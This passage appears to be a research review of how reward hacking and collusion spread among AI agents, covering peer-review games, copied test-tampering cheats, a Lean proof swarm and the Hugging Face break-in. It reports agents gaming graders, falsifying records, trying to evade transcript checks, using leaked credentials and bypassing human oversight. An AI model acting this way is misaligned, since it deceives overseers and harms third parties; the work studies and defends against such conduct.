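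Because the trained agents rejected more often, they were told 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. But they were less likely to relax their standards in response. After such feedback, untrained agents loosened the rule in their notes 78 percent of the time and then accepted in 72 percent of those cases. Trained agents loosened it 32 percent of the time and then accepted in 9 percent of those cases. The new behaviour also persisted when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule, halved or doubled the message limit, or paired a trained agent with an untrained one.

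Training had removed nearly all the parallel rule-breaking, but the one mutual acceptance that remained was closer to collusion in the narrow sense. After seven episodes of rejecting, one agent wrote that it might accept its partner's work if the partner accepted its own. In its next verdict, it cited their mutual agreement.

### How far the training result goes

It is unclear which part of the method accounts for its results. Luo and colleagues removed one component, the credit for an agent's own task. After four rounds of training without it, mutual acceptance occurred in 25.0 percent of episodes in six-episode runs, compared with 8.3 percent for the full method, and the agents solved 80.8 percent of their tasks, compared with 86.7 percent. Luo and colleagues did not train versions with the outcome reward or a single score per run, so the case against those rests on the algebra.

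The trained agents were also less strict when the log could be sent. In runs without the tight message limit, a looser check that ignores formatting found that the complete log failed to arrive for 56 of 200 verdicts. The trained agents still accepted in 42 of those cases (75 percent), although in 18 of the 42 they had received at least 90 percent of the log, which is a much smaller lapse than accepting on a summary. Untrained agents accepted in 70 of 74 such cases. Training thus taught the model to reject when the log could not be sent, but improved its behaviour much less when the log could be sent but did not arrive in full.

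The results for faulty work follow the same pattern. Under the tight limit, the trained agents rejected 25 of 26 faulty pieces, up from 5 of 26 before training. But they also rejected 164 of the 174 correct ones, as the rule required, so most of the gain in catching faults came from rejecting almost everything. When the log could be sent, they rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces, compared with 8 of 26 before training.

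PROVE also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check and agents cannot forge. A rule that code must pass its tests before approval qualifies, but a rule that requires a convincing argument does not. The study covers one model and one two-agent game.

### Was the rule impossible?

An agent that follows the rule in this game rejects everything, and 87 percent of what it rejects is correct, so its verdicts give the principal no information about the work. A sensible human reviewer in the same position might well accept a good summary. On this view, the experiments show that the rule is badly designed, and calling the agents' response collusion blames them for coping with it. Cahyono partly agrees. He considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation, and thinks the problem is agents that keep doing it after the reward has stopped.

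He also provides the best evidence for the objection. In one version of the experiment, he told the agents that the message limit no longer applied, so that complete logs could get through, and planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. An established habit of mutual acceptance had not made the agents indifferent to faults. Agents with the habit accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

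Further tests with GPT-6 Luna also indicate that the agents had adopted a looser standard of evidence rather than a policy of protecting each other. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" would have lost the partner 10 points, the agents never lied in 60 answers. When the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted the work in 2 of 27 cases. When no messages could get through, they accepted it in 4 of 60.

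But the agents could have followed the rule. Their instructions were to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", and rejecting always complied. The objector can answer that the feedback came from the same source as the rule and repeatedly marked the agents' rejections as wrong. That makes their choice understandable, but whether it served the principal depends on whether a review based on summaries could find faults.

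In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the summaries apparently did not help untrained agents tell good work from bad. Under the tight message limit, the agents accepted 124 of 174 correct pieces of work (71 percent) and 21 of 26 faulty ones (81 percent), though with so few faulty pieces the difference between the two rates means little. Their acceptances were as uninformative as blanket rejection would have been, and more dangerous, because a principal who sees only rejections soon learns that the check is broken, whereas acceptances lead the principal to believe that somebody has checked the work.

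Luo and colleagues' runs without the tight limit are even harder to reconcile with the objection, because the agents could satisfy the rule from the start. Untrained agents still accepted work without the complete log in 47.5 percent of all verdicts, or 35.0 percent by the looser check. They also accepted 18 of 26 faulty pieces of work.

This seems to contradict Cahyono's result with the repaired channel, but the tests differ. His settings list the delivery of the planted work as scripted, so the agents apparently did not have to obtain the log themselves. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the agents had to send the log to each other and often sent only part of it. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than the mistakes of a partner running on the same model. Together, the results suggest that agents use good evidence when they have it but do not reliably insist on getting it.

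The agents in the game could also only accept or reject, so they could not report that the rule was unworkable, as a conscientious reviewer probably would. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested such an option with single agents on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Letting the agents stop and flag the task for a human cut the rate of cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

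Agents that are given a way to report a problem do not always use it well. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or query the other, for example because its instructions conflicted. The best model handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5 percent of pairs. Neither Cahyono nor Luo and colleagues gave agents in the peer-review game a way to report the problem, so it is not known how many of those that accepted without the log would have used one.

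## How an exploit spreads from one agent to others

Some agents in the peer-review game seemed to copy a partner's looser standard. Researchers can seldom prove copying from the record alone, because it would look much the same if two agents had found the same flaw separately. To prove it, they have to find out what the agent would have done without seeing the other's example.

### Learning a cheat from a teammate's code

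In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained two agents that cheat and gave their code to agents that did not. They started from two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They first trained each model on synthetic documents about testing software, which mentioned ways to fool the tests and called them misaligned, and then used reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems, rewarding the models for passing tests with known weaknesses. The Qwen model mostly learned to tamper with how test results were reported, and the Gemma model mostly learned to end the test run early.

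Fourteen other models, the targets, then worked on 163 new problems. Before each one, a target read three, five or ten of a source agent's programs, all labelled as having passed the automated grader. These programs were written for other problems, so the target could reuse their methods but not their answers. Its instructions neither allowed nor forbade cheating. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks could not fool. They inspected 400 such programs by hand and agreed with the label every time.

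The table gives the share of programs that were cheats for nine of the targets.

| Target | Tampering source, 3 examples | Tampering source, 10 examples | Early-ending source, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
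| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The examples caused the cheating, since no target cheated in more than 2.1 percent of its programs when the source had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues think the tampering trick spread better because it sits in a separate file that resembles ordinary test code, whereas a bare stop command looks unrelated to the problem.

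A low rate can mean that a model is able to copy the cheat but does not, or that it is unable to. Another experiment helps to separate these explanations by having the Qwen source write plans in plain language, most of which openly proposed the tampering trick, and having the targets write the code. Llama-3.3-70B, which had copied nothing from the source's programs, cheated on 16.0 percent of problems at its first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on only 6.4 percent. Llama apparently needed the method spelled out. Opus 4.7 could work it out from code, but was less likely to follow an open instruction to cheat than to adopt a file its team already seemed to use.

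GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on the set-up. Hu and colleagues let targets revise failed programs for up to eight rounds. In cases where its first program had failed, GPT-5.5 cheated 14.5 percent of the time after reading three examples from the tampering source, and 24.9 percent after reading ten. Repeated failure alone probably does not explain this, because the other 13 models, with an ordinary planner, cheated on at most 1 percent of problems even when they had up to 16 attempts. However, that experiment did not include GPT-5.5.

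### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next set up a chain of six agents running on the same model. Only the first agent read the source's code. Each later agent received the previous agent's passing programs as examples.

On the full set of problems, cheating generally faded because honest programs that passed made up more and more of the examples. It lasted longer on problems that the model had solved honestly in at most half of its attempts, where the early-ending trick became more common along the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Later agents hid the trick in normal-looking code and added comments defending it, which another model rated as increasingly persuasive. Examples from the last agent in such a chain spread cheating much more than examples from the Gemma model that had started it. With ten examples, cheating by Qwen3-235B rose from 15.6 to 87.1 percent,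 and cheating by fresh Gemini 3.1 Pro agents rose from 14.7 to 83.2 percent.

If agents are more likely to copy a cheat that comes with a good excuse, such cheats will make up a growing share of the examples. This can happen without any agent intending to persuade the next one.

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a rare cheat spreads. Let xₜ be the expected share of cheats among the passing programs at step t of the chain, and let each agent read k of the previous agent's passing programs. Let θ₁ be the probability that an attempt produces a successful cheat when exactly one of the k examples is a cheat. Let u₀, which must be above zero, be the probability that an attempt passes without a cheat when none of the examples is one. The theorem has three assumptions:

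- Each example is an independent, uniform draw, with replacement, from the previous agent's passing programs.
- The agent's response probabilities depend only on how many of its examples are cheats, and stay the same from step to step.
- The agent never cheats when none of its examples is a cheat.

Then

xₜ₊₁ = ℛxₜ + O(xₜ²), where ℛ = kθ₁/u₀.

For sufficiently small positive xₜ, the share of cheats decreases if ℛ < 1 and increases if ℛ > 1. If ℛ = 1, the direction of change depends on the higher-order terms.

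The formula follows from counting passing programs. When cheats are rare, an agent has one among its examples with probability about kxₜ, and if it does, it cheats with probability θ₁. So a fraction of about kθ₁xₜ of its attempts produce cheats, and about u₀ produce other passing programs. The ratio of the first to the second is ℛxₜ.

Suppose an agent reads five programs and cheats 10 percent of the time when one of them is a cheat. On hard problems, where it passes without cheating 25 percent of the time, ℛ = 5 × 0.1/0.25 = 2. If 2 percent of the passing programs are cheats at one step, about 4 percent will be at the next. On easier problems, where it passes without cheating 80 percent of the time, ℛ = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the share falls from 2 percent to about 1.25 and then 0.8 percent. The agent is just as likely to cheat after reading a cheat in both cases, but on easier problems more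 honest programs pass, so cheats make up a smaller share of the examples it reads next.

To compare the theorem with the chains, Hu and colleagues estimated ℛ by giving Gemini models one cheat and four correct programs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, ℛ was 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with a comment defending it, and below 1 when it did not. In the actual chains, cheating rose sharply between the second and third steps, as the comments became common.

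They then added correct programs from outside the chain. If these make up a proportion π of all candidate programs, the factor becomes

ℛ(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π).

In the hard-problem example, ℛ falls from 2 to 1 when π is 0.2. For the real chains, the calculated value of π needed to bring ℛ down to 1 was about 0.53. Cheating grew when no honest work was added, persisted when π was 0.36, and declined when π was 0.53 or 0.69. At 0.69, all three chains stopped passing on cheats by the third step. This is a good test of the theory because the experiment changed the amount of honest work directly instead of comparing models that differ in many other ways.

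The theorem covers only rare cheats, but an agent that reads a source's work may find mostly cheats. Suppose an agent cheats 2 percent of the time after seeing one cheat among five programs and passes honestly 50 percent of the time after seeing none. Then ℛ is 0.2, and a rare cheat soon disappears. If all five programs are cheats, though, the same agent might cheat 90 percent of the time and pass honestly only 5 percent of the time, so about 95 percent of its passing programs would be cheats. Cheating can therefore persist in a group of such agents if it is already widespread, even though a single cheater would not cause it to spread.

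### Giving the cheater more work

A cheating agent can also gain influence without any other agent copying it, if a manager that assigns work trusts its pass rate. Hu and colleagues had a manager model assign each problem to one of four coders, one of which was a source agent. The manager could see every coder's earlier programs and how often they had passed the weak tests. Several managers chose the source agent more often than they chose an untrained version of the same model in its place, and they still did so when Hu and colleagues removed all information about the coders' size and cost. If the coders also share their programs, the others read more cheats when the manager sends the cheating agent more work.

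In another test, a model combined four candidate programs into a final answer. When the source's program was the only one that had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a cheat in up to 42.7 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in up to 34.5 percent, although several other models never did. When an honest program had also passed, every model submitted a cheat in less than 1 percent of cases.

### What an accepted cheat changes

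Hu and colleagues had to train their sources to cheat, whereas Vaid (2026) used only released models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments at Harvard Business School. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and 16,129 of these ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The problems came from ImpossibleBench. Each had one test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not finish honestly, an option that the peer-review game lacked. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs for the same problem, usually labelled to show whether each had been accepted.

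When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, compared with 33 percent in the first round of working in teams, when the record was still empty. The increase came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, not from teamwork itself. The sentence said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The first-round cheating in teams was parallel exploitation, since no agent had seen another's work.

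In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that could see an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that could see only honest work. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the example, because some problems invite cheating more than others, and teams with those problems are likely to have both early and late cheats. Vaid made a fairer comparison by varying how many accepted cheats the record contained:

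| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Nearly half of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents would have cheated without an example, so much of the cheating in the second column is not copying. The GPT-4.1 results are clearer evidence of copying, because those agents seldom cheated without an example.

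Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not end it. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The rate was 68 percent when a notice below the cheat stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. These cheats then appeared in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there also cheated.

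Unlike all the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The results don't support a simple ranking of developers by how readily their models copy exploits, because in Hu and colleagues' experiments Claude Opus 4.7 copied the most and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. The two studies used different model versions and tasks. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule and an honest way to stop, while Hu and colleagues' targets had neither.

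### New problems and larger groups

Learning to cheat in general is more serious than copying an answer to one problem. Vaid tested whether cheating carried over by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The effect depended mostly on the agent keeping its own conversation from the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Private notes had also mattered little in the peer-review game.

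Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the record had no labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one.

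These figures come from one programming problem. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these agents were apparently in separate networks with their own planted cheaters, where the cheat did not spread. The results show that a cheat can spread between neighbours even if nobody labels it as accepted, but not how often this happens.

Most of Vaid's other experiments also planted the first cheat. They measure what agents do after seeing a cheat, so they are weak evidence of how often a team would cheat in normal use. Suppose an agent working alone cheats on one in 1,000 problems. In a team of 16, some agent will then cheat first on about 1.6 percent of problems. If every teammate sees that cheat and copies it 90 percent of the time, the average agent cheats on about 1.4 percent of problems. That is a small share, but 14 times the rate for an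 agent working alone. An evaluation of single agents would miss this increase, and an experiment with a planted cheat would greatly exaggerate the danger.

### A swarm that found its own cheat

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described cheating that arose in a swarm of AI agents without anyone planting it. The Indian Express gives the title of their paper as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to study collaboration. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that automatically stored every proof the grader accepted. The instructions forbade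 cheating and said that the grader would detect any attempt.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents proved 37 of the conjectures honestly. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck on a technical fault in the grader and, while working around it, discovered a way to change what a conjecture meant without changing its text, so that a trivial proof would pass. Other agents found such proofs in the library, worked out the method and wrote it into their own files. Within 27 minutes of the discovery, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 conjectures.

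Only 14 agents cheated, nine without hesitation and five after first refusing. Another 24 audited proofs, warned others or complained, and 62 never noticed. A minority could do this much damage because the system closed a problem permanently once it had accepted a proof, so the 14 agents needed fewer than three false proofs each, on average, to close all 34 problems.

This rule also put pressure on the honest agents, because an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem at any moment to another agent's false one (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Some agents that had begun honestly came to treat the automated checks as the real rules after seeing the grader accept false proofs. One wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", The Next Web reports.

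Nobody had told the 24 objectors to police the others. Prover-beta lost a difficult problem, found the trick in the library and told three other agents that they had been swindled. It also filed bug reports, and Kumari writes that it stopped work until someone restored the system's integrity. Prover-rho confirmed in its own test that a false proof would pass, posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Some proposed sound repairs, such as checking the final meaning of a theorem against the original in a separate environment.

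None of this could stop the cheating, because the agents could not remove a proof, block another agent or reopen a problem, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. Vaid suggests another reason, that warnings lose most of their effect once a system has accepted a cheat. That may explain why the cheaters carried on. But 62 agents never learned of the issue, and the locked problems would have stayed locked even if every cheater had listened.

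The case shows that a cheat can arise and spread in a group of ordinary agents, but it is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments are. All the agents ran on one model, so some of the nine might have found the flaw independently. Copying is still the likelier explanation for most of them, because the method was in the agents' own files and their behaviour changed quickly after almost an hour of honest work. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, and that one agent guessed that the problems were a test of exploitation and alignment. Some of the good behaviour may therefore have come from agents that thought someone was watching.

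### Why agents copy

People break rules more often when they see others get away with it. Vaid thinks agents respond to an accepted cheat in the same way, because it shows them what the group tolerates. The agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, much as an agent in the Hugging Face incident mentioned its peers. But stated reasons can be wrong, and agents also get practical information from an acceptance about what the grader will let through.

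Several of Vaid's results are hard to explain by a group norm alone. The sentence about acceptance led 30 of 68 agents to cheat with no teammates to imitate. Adding a header that said the record was for information only should have weakened any sense of permission, but it reduced cheating with GPT-4.1 only from 86 to 80 percent. When Vaid removed the labels from a record with an accepted cheat, 74 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels.

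The reversed acceptance gives only a rough idea of how much each influence matters for GPT-5.6 Luna, because the figures come from two experiments with different samples. Without an example, 44 percent cheated. The rate rose to 68 percent when the record showed a cheat that an audit had condemned, and to 96 percent when the acceptance stood. The first increase, of 24 points, cannot come from approval, so it probably comes from seeing a method that works. The second, of 28 points, may come from approval or from the absence of a penalty.

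A "rejected" label may also be less informative than it looks. Vaid's agents could run the visible tests themselves and confirm that the rejected program passed, so they had reason to doubt the label or to think that a slightly different version would succeed.

A third possibility is that agents copy cheats because honest work has failed to earn the reward. Most of the evidence fits this. In Vaid's experiments, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent, even though the agents had seen no cheat to imitate. GPT-5.5 began to copy Hu and colleagues' sources only after its own programs had failed. Models that combined candidate programs almost never chose a cheat when honest code had passed. Prover-theta discovered its trick when it was stuck.

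"Reward" here means success as the instructions and the grader define it, because the targets received no training during these experiments. The three explanations also work together. An agent that cannot pass honestly has a motive to cheat, a teammate's cheat shows it how, and the acceptance of that cheat removes a reason to hold back. The motive seems to matter most for whether a cheat spreads at all, since cheating faded quickly in Hu and colleagues' chains wherever honest solutions were plentiful. These explanations do not account for why Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault every time, even though it had the same motive and saw the same example. Differences in training are the obvious candidate, but nobody has identified which part of the training is responsible.

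### Review and warnings

Hu and colleagues tested code review in the experiment with the planner that proposed cheats. In one version, the coder had to check whether its program really solved the problem before submitting it. This reduced cheating for every model, although most still cheated sometimes. In another version, a separate verifier accepted or rejected each program. Most verifiers stopped most cheats, but they let more through when they could see that a program had passed the tests. When rejected programs went back to the planner and coder for another try, every verifier reduced the number of cheats in the final submissions, several to zero or nearly zero. However, even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

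An imperfect verifier can stop a rare cheat from spreading. If it accepts a share a_H of the cheats and a share a_N of the other passing programs, and only accepted programs reach the next agent, the growth factor becomes ℛ × a_H/a_N. With Hu and colleagues' estimate of 3.4 for ℛ, cheating declines if a_H/a_N is below 1/3.4, or about 0.29. A verifier that accepts 90 percent of the other passing programs must accept fewer than about 26 percent of the cheats to make cheating decline.

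The calculation assumes that the next agent never sees what the verifier rejected. Vaid's AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, far more than this threshold requires. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and a third of the agents that saw them cheated. A verifier can keep cheats out of the final product and still fail to stop them spreading. Removing rejected programs from the record is the natural remedy, but Vaid leaves testing it to future research.

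Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early and appeared in the team chat. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 18 of 84 when an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the chat. When the record showed one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. A note inside the record, above the honest agent's own code, had almost no effect. In the large networks, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds with warnings and 30 percent without them.

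Other research makes the spread of bad behaviour look easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas in one agent, with an instruction to pass them on, and measured how many other agents adopted them. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans. The ideas could spread through a team of six coding agents and along chains of agents that met in pairs. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions almost completely prevented this, even when the researchers developed new versions of the ideas to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to delete the idea from its files.

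Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Agents with their own task were less likely to pass an idea on, mainly because the task distracted them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone does not protect a model.

Copied cheats may be harder to stop than planted ideas. An agent gains nothing on its own task by adopting a planted love of whales, but copying a cheat lets it pass a test that it is failing. Having a task therefore does not protect a coding agent, because the task gives it a motive to copy. A planted idea also has to include a request to spread it, which a warned agent can recognise, while a cheat is part of ordinary work that the agent is supposed to read. The instructions in Vaid's experiments stated the rule against cheating but did not warn agents that a teammate's accepted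 work might break it. Such a warning would be closer to the one that Papadopoulos and colleagues used.

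## Coordination through messages and shared storage

Most of the agents in these experiments learned of a cheat by reading finished work. Agents that can write to each other can also agree on an exploit that none of them could start alone, divide up the search for exploits, and combine partial discoveries. Seeing others take part may reassure an agent that has doubts.

### What a channel adds

Agreement matters most when an exploit needs more than one agent. In the earlier example, where a coder and a tester cannot see each other's work, an agent gains by exploiting the reward only if the probability that the other does too is above 0.375. Suppose the coder first sends a message naming the false answer its program will return. If the probability that the tester acts on this message is above 0.375, the coder does best to return that answer, and a tester that believes the message does best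 to write matching tests. The message also means that they no longer have to guess the same false answer out of ten, which had raised the threshold to about 0.86.

The tester can trust the coder's message because they share a reward, and a coder that misled the tester would earn nothing. Sellers have less reason to trust each other. In the example of the two shops, a shop that promises a high price and then undercuts the other earns 15 that week instead of 10. Messages can still help the shops raise their prices together. A shop that raises its price alone earns 2 a week instead of 6 until the other follows, and the shops can avoid this loss by agreeing on a date.

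Pooling discoveries can make an even bigger difference. Suppose an exploit has two steps, and each of 100 agents has an independent 1 in 100 chance of working out each step. If the agents cannot share what they find, a single agent must work out both steps, and the chance that any of them does is about 1 percent. If they can share, different agents can find different steps. The chance that at least one agent finds a given step is about 63 percent, so the chance that the group finds both is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 percent.

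### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents building their own communication channel is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI described it in a technical report and let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

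The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must attack a given program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

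On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

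Each of these agents received its own score, not a shared reward. They had many different tasks, so one agent's solution was often useless to another. But the same scorer judged all of them, so a general way of fooling it would have helped every agent that was stuck. A flaw in a shared scorer can therefore give agents a reason to cooperate even when their tasks are unrelated.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They did not submit these answers because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the answers would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected. They tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsify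 their own records and interfere with the scoring, but by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July, an agent found access credentials that had leaked online and posted them to the board. Many agents hoped that the company's systems held records that would reveal how the scorer worked. Early the next day the same agent made the first advance into those systems, and a different agent went further that afternoon. Other agents built on both advances. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined it. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

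### Dividing the work and the risk

One agent did much of the early organising. It had the same task as the board's founder but a far larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

The agents also made rules about who could change shared files and how others could object, but these rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another posted under the wrong name and set off an action by mistake. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

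METR judged that the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is mostly an estimate, because nobody ran the comparison. In one case, though, the reason is clear, because an agent stops running when it submits its work and so can never learn how the scorer handles its own submission. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. This passes the partner test for joint exploitation, because the information is useful only if another agent is still running. It was also collusion, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently.

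Such experiments could ruin the submission of the agent that ran them, and a successful one helped only other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have read the board and left the experiments to others, but METR noticed no such free-riding. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget, and some of these agents described their choice to volunteer as altruistic.

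The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because many volunteers had already seen the answer to their own task and believed that this alone would disqualify them. One agent that agreed to end its run reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still expected to pass, estimated that its experiment would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might spoil its submission in more than 20 percent, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. The agents seem to have wanted to help each other, but at least some also considered what they might lose.

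### Why they joined

METR had AI analysts label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. When the analysts chose one main motive for each agent, it was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

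OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it describes as a familiar form of reward hacking. The two motives overlap, because an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt for either purpose. METR's reading better fits what the agents already knew. Many were sure that their task had no legitimate solution, and they could already produce the answers, but they lacked a way to make those answers look honest.

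It is harder to tell how much the agents reassured each other. The agent that mentioned "peers doing it" also gave the impossibility of its task as a reason in the same passage. METR's list of motives has no category for reassurance, so the number of agents influenced by reassurance is unknown.

Agents also sometimes used the board to restrain each other. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked the others for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But agents also used the board in place of human oversight. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the board instead.

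### Would they have done it alone?

There is no comparison group for estimating how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, because nobody has rerun the evaluation without the board and nearly all of METR's transcripts come from agents that used it. The agents on the board were at most about 6 percent of those OpenAI launched, and they were probably more inclined to cheat than the rest, since they had found the board while looking for a way around their task.

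An agent had already done something similar on a smaller scale during a training run in May. It could not find a file it needed and, apparently on its own initiative, used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token to look for it. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the July attack when their tasks were harder and when they had reasoned for longer. These findings suggest that agents had the motive before the board existed, and that the board mainly gave them the means to act on it.

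The test conditions were also unusual, so the incident is a poor guide to how often deployed agents would behave this way. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. In OpenAI's later tests, running agents with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

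METR's account has weak points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis and sometimes made errors or described malicious acts too charitably. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, though the only falsifications METR found were small tests. The message counts come from the stored board, so they are more reliable than the claims about motives.

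### A private channel in a cooperative team

Controlled experiments can compare how agents behave with and without a private channel. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and co-authors placed agents in teams that had to schedule meetings, divide up software tasks or transfer hospital patients. In some runs, two team members had a private channel in addition to the public one.

The researchers measure collusion by how much reward the team loses. Let F(x) be the team's reward for a combination of choices x, and let x* be the best combination or, in practice, the one the team reaches in normal operation. A group S of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if

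F(x*) − F(x_S, x₋S) ≥ Δ,

where x_S stands for the group's choices, x₋S for baseline choices by everyone else, and Δ is above zero. The difference on the left is called regret. A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bears the loss. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice, and the advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of the group.

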